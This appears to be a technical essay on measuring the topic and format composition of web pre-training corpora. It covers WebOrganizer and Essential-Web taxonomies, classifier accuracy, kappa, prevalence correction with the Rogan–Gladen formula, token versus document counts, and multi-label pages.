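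Twelve fields also produce too much detail to print. The 23.6 billion pages of Essential-Web have 14.1 million different combinations of main labels. That detail helps a developer search for, say, mathematics tutorials with advanced reasoning. But a reader who wants an overview needs separate tables for a few of the fields, starting for most purposes with subject and page type.

### Rules for borderline pages

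Many pages could fit either of two categories, even when the list is short. The WebOrganizer definitions include rules for the common cases, and these rules affect what each category's share of the data means.

| Page | Where it goes | What a reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to choosing health insurance | Finance & Business | The health share leaves out text about paying for care |
| Mathematics lesson for schools | Science & Technology | Education & Jobs doesn't measure how much text is educational |
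| Report on a fraud case | Finance & Business | Crime & Law leaves out financial crime |
| Detailed description of a tourist destination | History | The history share includes some travel writing |
| Cooking recipe | Tutorial | Recipes share a format with DIY instructions and online courses |
| Newspaper editorial | Nonfiction Writing | The news share leaves out part of what newspapers publish |
| Newspaper interview | Audio Transcript | The same |

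These choices are all defensible, because the insurance guide is about money and an editorial differs from a news report. But readers can't infer them from the category names alone. A publisher who used the 9.0% for news articles to estimate how much of a corpus came from newspapers would get too low a figure. No other row would supply the missing part, because the nonfiction category also includes essays, memoirs and obituaries from elsewhere.

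Using topic and format together can sometimes recover a distinction that a classification rule hides. Recipes are classified as tutorials by format and Food & Dining by topic, so documents with both labels are largely recipes. This doesn't work for comment sections and forums, which can be about any topic.

Wettig and colleagues also gave the labelling model general instructions to choose the most prominent topic when a page had several, and to keep topic and format separate. An extract from a novel about a first date therefore belongs to Social Life, not Literature, and a research paper about the law is not a Legal Notice. They included five difficult examples, each with an explanation of the right answer.

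Clear rules seem to help people too. In the Babbar26 project, two sets of labels initially agreed on the genre of 84.5% of 1,110 pages. After Bournonville and colleagues added rules for ambiguous cases and repeated the labelling, agreement rose to 97.1%. The second round used the same pages, so part of the gain may have come from annotators reconsidering cases they had already seen. Choosing among five genres, as they did, is also much easier than choosing among 24.

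A scheme also needs a rule for pages that fit none of its categories. Hojel and colleagues let the labeller mark a page type as unclassified. The WebOrganizer topics have no such option, so the labeller has to put a login page or an error message under some topic, which slightly inflates that topic's share. An "other" category would avoid this, and if it grew large, the designers would know they had left out a topic.

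### Testing whether two axes repeat each other

If nearly all health pages were news articles and vice versa, a format label would add little to a topic label. Wettig and colleagues checked for this overlap by comparing how often each topic appears with each format to how often it would if the two were unrelated.

Suppose a topic T makes up 10% of pages and a format F also makes up 10%. If the two were unrelated, 10% of the pages on the topic would have the format, which is 1% of all pages. Normalised pointwise mutual information turns the difference between the expected and actual share into a score:

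NPMI = log[p(T,F) / (p(T) × p(F))] ÷ log[1 / p(T,F)]

Here p(T) and p(F) are the shares of pages with the topic and with the format, and p(T,F) is the share with both. If p(T) and p(F) are each 10%, chance alone would give a joint share of 1%. If the joint share is actually 5%, the numerator is log(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = log 5, or 1.61, and the denominator is log(1 ÷ 0.05) = log 20, or 3.00. The score is about 0.54, which is a strong association. If the joint share is 1%, the numerator is log 1 = 0, so the score is 0. If it is 10%, every page on the topic has the format and vice versa, and the score is 1. Pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance get a negative score.

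Most WebOrganizer pairs scored close to zero. One exception was the Documentation format with the Software Development topic, as expected, since the format covers technical writing such as programming manuals and source code. High scores across the whole table would be a concern, but a high score for one pair doesn't mean the scheme is faulty.

Wettig and colleagues summarised the whole table with normalised mutual information, 2I(T;F) ÷ [H(T) + H(F)]. I(T;F) is the average, over all pages, of the logarithm in the numerator of the previous formula. H(T) and H(F) measure how uncertain someone would be about a page's topic and format, respectively, before looking at it. The result is 0 if knowing one label doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if either label is enough to determine the other. WebOrganizer scored about 0.10.

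That score is low, but it still indicates some connection between topic and format. In a scheme with just two topics and two formats, all equally common, a score of 0.10 would mean that someone who knew a page's topic could guess its format correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The calculation is different with 24 topics and 24 formats, but the example suggests some caution about multiplying a topic's share by a format's share to estimate how common the combination is. Health was 6.5% of the sample and news articles were 9.0%, so health news would be 0.6% if the two were unrelated. The true figure could be well above or below that. Since every page already has both labels, a developer can count the pages in each combination and publish the result.

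Hojel and colleagues ran the same test on their fields and got an average of about 0.08. They left out one of the two page-type lists and the two broader subject levels, which obviously repeat other fields. This is fair for comparing the remaining fields, but the average is better than it would be for all twelve.

### Letting a program find the groups

A developer can have a program form groups of similar pages instead of drawing up categories by hand. Wettig and colleagues tried this for comparison, using a small model to turn each page into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar pages. They then applied k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each page to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

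With 24 clusters, the overlap measured by normalised mutual information was 0.46 with WebOrganizer's topics and 0.13 with its formats. The clusters therefore largely reflected subject matter and mostly failed to separate formats such as product pages and tutorials. Using 576 clusters, one for every pair of topic and format, changed these figures by no more than 0.03. Only one embedding model was tested, and one that is more sensitive to style might do better on format. Still, the result is good evidence that developers who want a record of formats can't rely on ordinary clustering.

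Clusters have other drawbacks in a public record. They have no names, so somebody has to read samples and decide what each one is about. Clustering next year's corpus will also produce different groups, so the two years' tables won't be comparable. Clustering is better suited to exploring text before anyone has chosen categories, which is how Dodge and colleagues used it on the pages that C4's blocklist had removed.

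Free-form tags have a similar weakness. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes any number of tags for each document, such as a topic, a place or a tone. The tags can capture details that no fixed list would include, but one cooking page might get the tag "recipes" and another "baking", and someone would have to group the tags before summarizing them in a table.

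### Genre labels and languages other than English

Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to sort the web and that theirs is not a definitive "ground truth". Linguists have for decades sorted texts by register, or genre, which is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as an interview or a set of instructions. They divide up the web differently from Wettig and colleagues.

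*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses nine main registers and 25 subregisters, which group pages differently from WebOrganizer's categories. News and blogs both come under Narrative, while reviews and sermons come under Opinion. Machine translation has its own category, which held 306 billion tokens in the paper's English data, about three times as many as How-to-Instructions. WebOrganizer classifies a machine-translated product page as a product page. In the register scheme, a page can also have several registers or none, which fits the observation in *Beyond the English Web* (2021) that some web documents don't clearly belong to any.

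*The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of genres for 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages. Here is where the hospital's guide would probably go in each scheme.

| Scheme | Basis of the labels | Likely label for the hospital guide |
|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | Style, intent and venue | Customer Support |
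| Hojel and colleagues (own list) | Broad page type | Reference / Encyclopedic / Educational |
| Myntti and colleagues | Register | How-to-Instructions |
| Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues | Genre | Instruction |
| Bournonville and colleagues | Visible layout | Article |

Two careful people could report very different amounts of instructional text for the same corpus. Bournonville and colleagues warn that existing genre schemes are incompatible and that even categories with similar names often differ in scope, so two tables can't be compared just by matching their category names.

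A category scheme can also work less well in another language. News makes up more than 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collected, compared with 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Readers learn little about a corpus from a category that holds 70% of it, so the researchers also sorted the texts by subject, using 17 topics from a standard list for journalism. Five of those topics, led by sport and politics, accounted for about 60% of the news in each language. The researchers rightly didn't report topics for forums, adverts or anything else, because they had tested the topic labels only on news, and a list made for one kind of text may not suit others.

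Registers may carry over between languages fairly well. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) found the same distinct registers in all 60 languages. But it treated crawled web text as a single register, while acknowledging that such text contains many smaller ones, from sales copy to forums. It therefore doesn't settle whether a list of 24 web formats would work equally well in every language. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) included register labels in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, a collection covering 193 languages, which researchers could use to check this on a large scale.

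For a developer with no special needs, a scheme that others already use is usually best because it lets readers compare corpora. The Romanian study reused WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats to compare Romanian text with English. It lists two of the topics as "Science, Math & Technology" and "History & Geography", names that make their contents clear.

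## Labelling billions of pages and measuring the errors

At thirty seconds a page, one person working without a break would need about 22,000 years to label the 23.6 billion pages of Essential-Web. A large language model is faster, but still too slow and expensive to label every page. Developers therefore use one as an annotator model, which labels a sample. They then train a much smaller model, called a distilled classifier, to reproduce those labels, and run it on the rest of the corpus.

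### From a sample to a table

Wettig and colleagues started with a sample of one million web pages from a different Common Crawl collection than the one they wanted to describe, though both collections had gone through similar cleaning.

The prompt for the annotator model contains the page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, the definitions of the 24 categories and five worked examples of difficult pages. Each category has a letter from A to X. The categories and examples appear in a new random order for every page, because language models can be biased towards an option by its position in a list. With a fixed order, that bias would inflate the same category every time.

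The annotator has to start its answer with one letter. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, Wettig and colleagues could read off the probabilities of the 24 letters and rescale them to add up to 1. For the hospital's guide to preparing for an operation, the format probabilities might be 0.70 for Customer Support, 0.25 for Tutorial and 0.05 for everything else. Recording only the most likely letter would lose the information that Tutorial was a plausible second choice.

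The distilled classifier, which has 140 million parameters, learns to reproduce these probabilities. In the usual version of this method, the penalty for each page during training is

loss = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)

where p(k) is the annotator's probability for category k, q(k) is the classifier's, and the sum runs over all the categories. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For the hospital guide, counting "everything else" as one category, a perfect match gives a penalty of 0.75. A classifier that put 0.99 on Customer Support and split the rest evenly would get 1.60, even though it picked the right winner.

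Training had two stages. The first used labels for the million pages from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The second used labels from the 405-billion-parameter version, which labelled 100,000 of those pages. Wettig and colleagues kept 20,000 of the 100,000 for testing and trained on the other 80,000. The first stage helped most with the hardest categories. Accuracy on the worst format was 80.5% with both stages and 74.1% with the second alone, while average accuracy differed by only 1.6 points. Including the web address raised format accuracy from 88.9% to 91.8%.

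Wettig and colleagues trained one classifier for topics and another for formats, ran both on every page of their 200-billion-token corpus, and added up the text in each category.

### What labelling costs

*Essential-Web v1.0* describes the same procedure on a much larger scale. Hojel and colleagues used Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to label 104.6 million pages, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier on a sample of those labels. They also considered using DeepSeek-V3 as the annotator. Its labels matched those of their reference models more closely, but it ran at a tenth of the speed with the software they had at the time.

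The 32-billion-parameter model could label 1.4 pages per second on one GPU, and the small classifier about 70. The classifier's smaller size made labelling only 3.6 times faster. Shortening the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and leaving out the long prompt, which a trained classifier doesn't need, made it another 1.4 times faster. Labelling the whole corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 GPUs. The larger model would have needed more than a year on the same GPUs.

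That works out at roughly 4 GPU-hours per million pages. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used a larger classifier, with 4 billion parameters, to record 18 properties for each of three billion documents. This classifier needs 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents, though on a different chip. A company that trains large models can afford either, and labelling only a sample costs a tiny fraction as much.

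Simpler classifiers take less computation but make more mistakes. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute replaced WebOrganizer's topic classifier with fastText, a much simpler program that scores a page by the words and word fragments in it. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes a small classifier trained on embeddings of each page's first 512 tokens. It ran 50 times faster than a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier like Essential-Web's, and accuracy fell by 7.5% on average. But accuracy fell by 17.4% on WebOrganizer's 24 formats, probably because a page's format often becomes clear only further down. Reading only the openings of pages is therefore a poor way to save computation when the table of formats needs to be reliable.

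### What the accuracy figures measure

Wettig and colleagues report that their classifiers are 93.5% accurate for topics and 91.8% for formats, falling to 87.1% and 80.5% for the worst categories. These figures measure how often a classifier chose the same category as the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, not how often people would agree with the classifier.

They also cover only the pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, which were 86% of pages for topic and 79% for format. Across all pages, the topic classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% (0.935 × 0.86), if it was wrong on every remaining page, to 94%, if it was right on all of them. For formats the range is 73% to 94%. The real figures are probably below the published ones, because pages on which Llama was less confident are likely to be harder for a small model too.

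The annotator is also inconsistent. When Wettig and colleagues ran it again with the categories and examples in a different random order, 2% of the topic labels and 3% of the format labels changed. It had labelled these pages with high confidence, so even a perfect imitation of it could hardly score above 98% on topics or 97% on formats.

The fastText classifier in *Olmo 3* matched the annotator's topic on 76.2% of WebOrganizer's 20,000 held-out pages. These include the pages on which Llama was unsure, so the result should be compared with the range of 80% to 94% rather than with 93.5%. The fastText classifier, which needs less compute, is therefore between 4 and 18 points worse.

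Tests like these can't detect a mistake that the annotator makes consistently, because the classifier learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Idahl and colleagues checked their classifier against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and acknowledge that the two could share errors that people would notice. They also found that some commercial models refused to label objectionable documents, so the researchers labelled a few by hand. A developer who dropped the documents that a model refused to label would undercount the pages that a school, for example, would most want to know about.

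### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high by luck. Suppose 5% of the pages in a sample are about religion. Two labellers who never read the pages, and each wrote "religion" on a random 5% of them, would still agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a score that allows for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 96% of the pages in this example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. If half the pages were about religion, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92.

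Hojel and colleagues changed the measure because many pages fit two categories. Each annotator can give a page up to two labels per field, and two annotators agree if they share at least one. The formula stays the same, but chance agreement now depends on how often each annotator gives a second label as well as which labels it uses. They compared the distilled classifier with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, and averaged the scores. The classifier scored 0.71 on random pages across all twelve fields, compared with 0.74 for the model it was distilled from. It scored 0.88 on WebOrganizer's formats.

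This rule is lenient. If one model labels a page as a tutorial and an FAQ, and another labels it as an FAQ and a product page, they count as agreeing. A composition table usually counts only the first label, and the models could agree less often on that label alone.

Kappa can also fall when raw agreement rises. On the field for education level, the distilled classifier agreed with the reference models on 98% of pages and had a kappa of 0.79, while the larger Qwen model agreed on 96% and had a kappa of 0.88. Chance agreement was 91% for the distilled classifier and 72% for the Qwen model, and a few disagreements lower kappa a great deal when chance agreement is high. It therefore helps to publish both raw agreement and kappa.

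Hojel and colleagues compared labels from two language models with labels from six people. The people, in two groups of three, labelled 1,150 documents for subject, format, reasoning depth and education level. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people in the same group, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model. Each person agreed more with the models than with the other people. Kappa between the two models was 0.81.

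Hojel and colleagues take this as support for using models' labels as the reference. It does suggest that one person's labels are a poor standard, at least when two of the four fields are matters of judgement. But high agreement between models doesn't make them right, since they learned from similar text and may make similar mistakes. It would be better to test the models against labels that several trained people had discussed and agreed on, and to report the results for topic and format separately.

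### Why small categories come out wrong

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human labels. The model matched the human format label on 74% of 640 segments and shared at least one topic with the human labels on 83%. The paper concludes that the labels are good enough to describe the whole collection but only approximate for any one segment. That can be true if the model wrongly adds as many items to a category as it wrongly leaves out. In a small category, these errors often don't balance, because there are far more items to wrongly add than to wrongly leave out.

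If 200 of 10,000 pages (2%) are about religion, a classifier with 90% recall will find 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it will also wrongly label 98 of the other 9,800 pages as religious. It will therefore label 278 pages as religious, or 2.8%, which is about two fifths too high, even though it made only 118 mistakes in 10,000 pages.

In general, if s is the true share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

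reported share = r × s + f × (1 − s)

With the same error rates, categories of different sizes come out like this.

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 2.8% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 18.8% |

The classifier overstates categories whose true share is below 9.1% and understates those above it. This threshold is f ÷ (1 − r + f), so it changes with the error rates. Whatever those rates are, if they are the same for every category, the table will make a corpus look more evenly spread than it is.

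Real classifiers have different error rates for each category. *Olmo 3* reports recall and precision for each topic, where precision is the fraction of pages given a label that are labelled correctly. If the annotator's labels are correct, dividing recall by precision gives the number of pages the classifier assigned to a topic as a fraction of the true number.

| Topic | Recall | Precision | Reported size compared with true size |
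|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.575 | 0.894 | 36% too low |
| Education & Jobs | 0.638 | 0.789 | 19% too low |
| History | 0.574 | 0.698 | 18% too low |
| Health | 0.820 | 0.824 | About right |
| Home & Hobbies | 0.797 | 0.704 | 13% too high |
| Software Development | 0.781 | 0.613 | 27% too high |

Adult pages made up 1.1% of the WebOrganizer sample. If that were the true share, this classifier would report about 0.7%. Its estimate of the health share is almost exactly right even though it misses 18% of health pages, because it wrongly adds nearly as many pages from other topics.

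### Working back to the true share

Someone who has measured the error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation above for s:

true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the religion example, that is (0.0278 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0178 ÷ 0.89 = 2%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test.

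The correction gives the share that the reference labels would have given. If the recall and false-positive rate were measured against Llama's labels, the corrected share still reflects Llama's mistakes. To get the share that human labels would give, a developer needs error rates measured against human labels.

Those rates are estimates, and for rare categories their uncertainty can be larger than the share being measured. Suppose the developer estimated the 1% false-positive rate by checking 2,000 pages that were not about religion. Because of sampling error, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The corrected share for religion would then be between 1.5% and 2.5%, which is still useful. For a category with a true share of 0.1%, the same uncertainty gives a range from below zero to 0.6%.

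*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that a corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a real case. The researchers applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had selected, about 78% of which were real cases. A corpus developer could do the same for a rare topic by first selecting pages that contain certain words, but the count would miss relevant pages that don't contain those words.

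A weak classifier causes a similar problem in categories of any size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, r − f, is small. A one-point error in the reported share becomes 1.1 points after correction when r − f is 0.89, and 5 points when it is 0.2.

The developer should therefore publish a range with each corrected figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to calculate it. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 pairs. They repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of papers and slightly different error rates, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For a web corpus, drawing whole websites instead of individual pages would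 make sense, because pages from the same site tend to resemble each other.

This method assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the material, which is doubtful for the web. A classifier that mistakes recipes for diet advice will produce more false health labels in a corpus full of food pages, so borrowing error rates from another corpus is risky. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating the error rates on a sample drawn and weighted in the same way as the main one. For a table of token shares, the error rates also need to give long documents more weight, because mislabelling a long document puts more tokens in the wrong category.

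Correcting each category's share separately can leave shares that don't add up to 100%. A developer can avoid this by recording how often pages from each category are mislabelled as each of the others, and then solving for all 24 shares together, but this requires checking many more pages.

### Counting documents or tokens

Imagine a corpus with 1,000 product pages of 200 tokens each and 10 theses of 50,000 tokens each.

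| | Documents | Share of documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 1,000 | 99% | 200,000 | 29% |
| Theses | 10 | 1% | 500,000 | 71% |

Both sets of percentages are correct. The share of tokens better reflects what a model learned from, because training goes through the text token by token. The share of documents is more useful for questions about the web, such as how many pages in a crawl were meant to sell something.

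*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) measured the text in thirteen public corpora and found a median document length of 244 tokens in C4, the cleaned web crawl from 2019, and 77,297 tokens in a collection of books. A book of median length therefore contains as many tokens as about 317 web pages of median length.

Long documents make token shares harder to estimate from a sample. When Freeburg sampled 267 scanned books published before 1929, one document of almost 8 million tokens made up 13.3% of the text. If that document had been about religion, a topic table based on the sample would have shown at least 13% religion.

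Token counts also give a single label a lot of influence. WebOrganizer's classifier takes at most 8,192 tokens as input, so it labels a 50,000-token thesis from about a sixth of its text. A token table then counts all 50,000 tokens under that label. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a table should name the one used.

### What a composition table has to state

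Freeburg mainly studied structural markup, such as heading symbols and bullet points, but the study also shows how much the choice of sample can change a result. Freeburg measured the share of 8,192-token stretches that contained no markup in several corpora, including Hansard, the record of debates in the UK Parliament. For Hansard, the share was 75.7% when documents were read from the beginning of a data file and 92.1% when they were read in random order. Both samples contained about 8 million tokens, but the median document was almost eight times shorter in the first.

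Topic shares are probably open to the same problem, because a data file may hold pages from the same site or the same few days. If someone labels only the first 10,000 pages in a file, the resulting shares could reflect one week's news rather than the whole dataset.

Without a record of the sampling rule, nobody can explain why two measurements differ. The markup-free share of a collection of converted PDFs was 15.3% in Freeburg's first round and 27.1% in a later sample balanced by topic. Freeburg says that for seven of the ten corpora in the first round, nobody had recorded the sample size, the sampling rule, the version of the corpus or the date, so those measurements can't be repeated exactly.

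The mix of topics also depends on the stage of processing at which pages are labelled. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion documents. Deduplication left 70.5 billion, keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and quality rules left the 23.6 billion that they labelled. The quality rules made exceptions for pages that looked like mathematics or code, so those subjects probably have a larger share of the final corpus than they had before those rules were applied. Readers can't tell how large that effect was from a table of the final corpus.

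A usable table therefore has to come with six facts. Here they are for the tables that Wettig and colleagues made.

| Fact | Entry for WebOrganizer |
|---|---|
| Sampling rule | Every page in a 200-billion-token corpus, which came from a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text |
| Unit | Tokens |
| Processing stage | After rule-based filtering and deduplication, before quality filtering and mixing |
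| Taxonomy version | The 24 topics and 24 formats in the 2025 paper, with their definitions |
| Classifier | Two 140-million-parameter models that imitate Llama 3.1 405B |
| Error rates | 93.5% agreement with Llama on topics and 91.8% on formats, for pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident |

The entry for error rates is the weakest of the six, because averages across all the categories aren't enough to correct the figure for any one category. Correcting the 1.1% for Adult would require that category's recall and false-positive rate, measured on a random sample of the same corpus, preferably against labels that people had agreed on.

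## Documents about more than one thing

WebOrganizer gives each page only one topic and one format. Wettig and colleagues told the annotator model to "choose the one that is most prominent" if several applied. A hospital newsletter with three paragraphs on flu vaccination and two on a council vote to close a ward would therefore count as health, and the composition table would not show the council vote. The researchers suggest that multi-label classification, which gives a page as many labels as apply, could handle such pages better, but they leave it to future work.

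### How much one label can hide

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages of equal length. In 300 of them, 60% of the text is about health and 40% is about politics. Each of the remaining 700 is about a single topic, neither health nor politics.

| Method | Health | Politics | Other topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per page | 30% | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of the text | 18% | 12% | 70% | 100% |
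| Every label that applies | 30% | 30% | 70% | 130% |

If each page gets only one label, the table shows no politics, although the corpus contains 120 pages' worth of political text. That text is counted as health, which makes the health figure 12 points too high. If each page gets every label that applies, politics appears on 30% of pages, but the figures add up to 130%, so readers can't treat them as shares of the corpus.

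Each document's single label in this example is correct, so a classifier could score 100% for accuracy and still produce a politics share of zero. Correcting for recall and false positives wouldn't help, because it only recovers the share that perfect single labels would give.

Mixed pages distort topic shares less when each topic is the main one on some pages and the minor one on others. If 200 of the other 700 pages were 60% politics and 40% health, single labels would give 30% health and 20% politics, while the true shares of the text would be 26% and 24%. The errors partly cancel, but not for a topic that usually takes up the smaller part of a page, as law may when a page about renting a flat ends with a paragraph on tenants' rights.

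Long documents are a particular problem because they have more room to change subject, and WebOrganizer's classifier normally reads only their opening. If a long report moved from medicine to law halfway through, the classifier would probably label all of it as health. For documents of more than 30,000 characters, Hojel and colleagues instead gave their models 10,000 characters each from the beginning, a random point in the middle and the end. This makes the model more likely to detect a change of subject, though the sample covers only a tenth of a 300,000-character book.

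### Why a page can be hard to label

A page with several topics is only one of the situations that a single label handles badly. The others need different remedies.

| Situation | Example | Effect of a single label | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page covers several topics | A newsletter on flu vaccination and a council vote | Every topic but the largest disappears | More labels, or a label for each passage |
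| One topic fits two definitions | A guide to choosing health insurance | The whole page goes to one side of a boundary | A published rule, or two labels |
| The page fits no definition | A login screen | The page goes into an arbitrary category | An "unclassified" option |

Every paragraph of the insurance guide is about paying for health care, so nobody could divide it into a health part and a finance part. WebOrganizer's rule puts such guides under Finance & Business, which is fine as long as readers know the rule. The newsletter has two subjects, so no rule could give it a correct single label. Allowing more labels wouldn't help with the login screen, which would end up in two arbitrary categories.

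WebOrganizer has no topic for login screens, but its formats include Truncated, which covers pages that require a login, and Spam / Ads, which covers pages with no apparent purpose.

### What low confidence suggests

The annotator model's probabilities give some indication of how common hard-to-label pages are. In a validation set of 10,000 pages, the model was less than 75% confident in 14% of its topic labels and 21% of its format labels. If a page is about both health and politics, the model may well split its probability between them.

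But a low probability doesn't show why a document was hard to classify. If the model gave the hospital's guide to preparing for an operation a probability of 0.70 for Customer Support and 0.25 for Tutorial, the guide would fall below the 75% line because both definitions fit it, even though it is a single, coherent document. A login screen or a garbled page could also fall below the line.

High confidence doesn't mean that a page has only one topic, either. The annotator had to pick the most prominent topic, which is clearly health on a page that is 60% health and 40% politics. All 300 mixed pages in the example could have health probabilities of 0.95 and never appear among the low-confidence pages.

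The share of mixed pages could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. For example, if readers found a substantial second topic in half of the low-confidence pages they sampled and a tenth of the high-confidence ones, the overall rate would be 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.1, or 15.6%, and more than half of the mixed pages would come from the high-confidence group. These rates are invented, but readers could measure the real ones with a few hundred pages. They would need to record why each page was difficult, since overlapping definitions require better rules and mixed pages require more labels.

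### Hybrid pages in linguistics

Linguists met this problem before anyone labelled pre-training corpora, mostly in work on registers, their counterpart to formats. Egbert, Biber and Davies distinguish fuzzy boundaries from hybrids in *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*. A boundary is fuzzy when two categories barely differ, as with "personal website" and "welcome/homepage", which people in an earlier study struggled to tell apart. A hybrid is a page with the characteristics of more than one register. In the same earlier study, people disagreed about whether a web page about a book was an article or a product for sale. Both answers were reasonable, because the page had a description, excerpts, review comments and a link to buy the book.

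Egbert and colleagues first expected that ordinary web users could pick a page's register from a list. They started with 78 categories that experts had compiled on a wiki, checked 200 random pages for missing categories, and arranged the results into 8 general registers with 68 subregisters. Biber, Egbert and Davies report in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* that agreement in the first pilot study was low, below 50% in some cases. They suggest that web pages are harder to classify than print because they lack its outward signs of register. A news report appears in a newspaper and a recipe in a cookbook, but a search for "horses" brings up pages of horse facts, care guides and descriptions of breed associations, many with no obvious register.

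After ten pilot studies, the researchers had replaced the list with a series of simpler questions, such as whether the text was interactive and what it was for. The answers led each person to a short list of registers. The researchers recruited 908 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and had four of them classify each page. They paid 11 cents per classification, or about $21,000 for the final 48,571 pages. Biber and colleagues say that people could now reliably identify the register of most pages, but agreement on the eight main registers of the resulting corpus, CORE, was only 0.66.

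Four people labelled each page in CORE, which makes some hybrids visible. Their votes often split between Narrative and Opinion. A page with two votes for each may be what Biber and colleagues call an opinionated narrative, such as a travel diary full of complaints about airlines. A single labeller would have put it in one register or the other, more or less by luck. But a split vote can't prove that a page is a hybrid, because people would also disagree if the boundary between the registers were fuzzy. Someone has to read the pages to tell which explanation is right.

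Several later studies, many from a group at the University of Turku in Finland, include hybrids in their labelling schemes. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) treats CORE's eight main registers as a multi-label task. *Beyond the English Web* applies one scheme to English, Finnish, French and Swedish pages and allows several labels per page. Each combination of labels was so rare that the paper's tables group all pages with more than one label under "Hybrids". A class called "Empty" holds texts whose register the annotators couldn't agree on. *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, which presents a corpus of Finnish pages, still lists unclear boundaries, annotator agreement and hybrid texts among the field's difficulties.

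A corpus developer would have the same problem with rare combinations. WebOrganizer's 24 formats can form 276 pairs, and most would probably have too few pages to be worth a row in a table. It would be more useful to publish the total share of pages with two formats and list the few most common pairs.

Some combinations are common enough to justify their own field. During the pilots, Egbert and colleagues changed how they handled reader comments after realising that a page of almost any register could have them. In WebOrganizer, a news report followed by 200 comments has to be either a News Article or a Comment Section. With a separate yes-or-no field for reader comments, the page could be labelled as news and the presence of comments would still be recorded.

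### Keeping the full probabilities

WebOrganizer's classifiers already calculate a probability for each of 24 topics and 24 formats. A developer can keep all 48 probabilities for each page, instead of only the most probable topic and format, and add up each one across the corpus. This mainly requires more storage. At one byte per probability, the 23.6 billion pages in Essential-Web would need about 1.1 terabytes, which is little for a corpus of that size.

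Summing the classifier's probabilities for each label, instead of counting each page under its most probable label, can improve a single-label table. If the classifier gives Customer Support a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 similar pages, and the annotator would choose that label for 700 of them, counting 700 is better than counting all 1,000. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that a label with a probability of 0.7 is right about 70% of the time.

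Adding up the classifier's probabilities doesn't solve the problem of mixed pages, because the probabilities express uncertainty about which single label is correct, not how the text divides. If the classifier gives each of the 300 mixed pages a probability of 0.95 for health and 0.05 for politics, the totals come to 28.5% health and 1.5% politics, but the true shares are 18% and 12%. A page about health insurance could also get 0.5 for Health and 0.5 for Finance & Business because it is unclear which definition applies, and a reader who took those numbers as proportions would wrongly conclude that half the page is about each topic.

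### Adding a second label

Hojel and colleagues let each page have up to two labels in each of their twelve fields. They define the full set of labels for a page d as

T(d) = ((λ₁, μ₁), …, (λₖ, μₖ))

where k is the number of fields. In field i, the primary label λᵢ comes from a fixed list Lᵢ, and every page must have one. The secondary label μᵢ can be anything else on the same list, or it can be ⊥, which means that the annotator gave no second label. For the subject of the hospital newsletter, λ would be medicine and μ would be politics.

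The distilled classifier writes a short code for each primary label, then another code or a "skip" for the secondary label, which adds very little to its answer and takes little extra compute.

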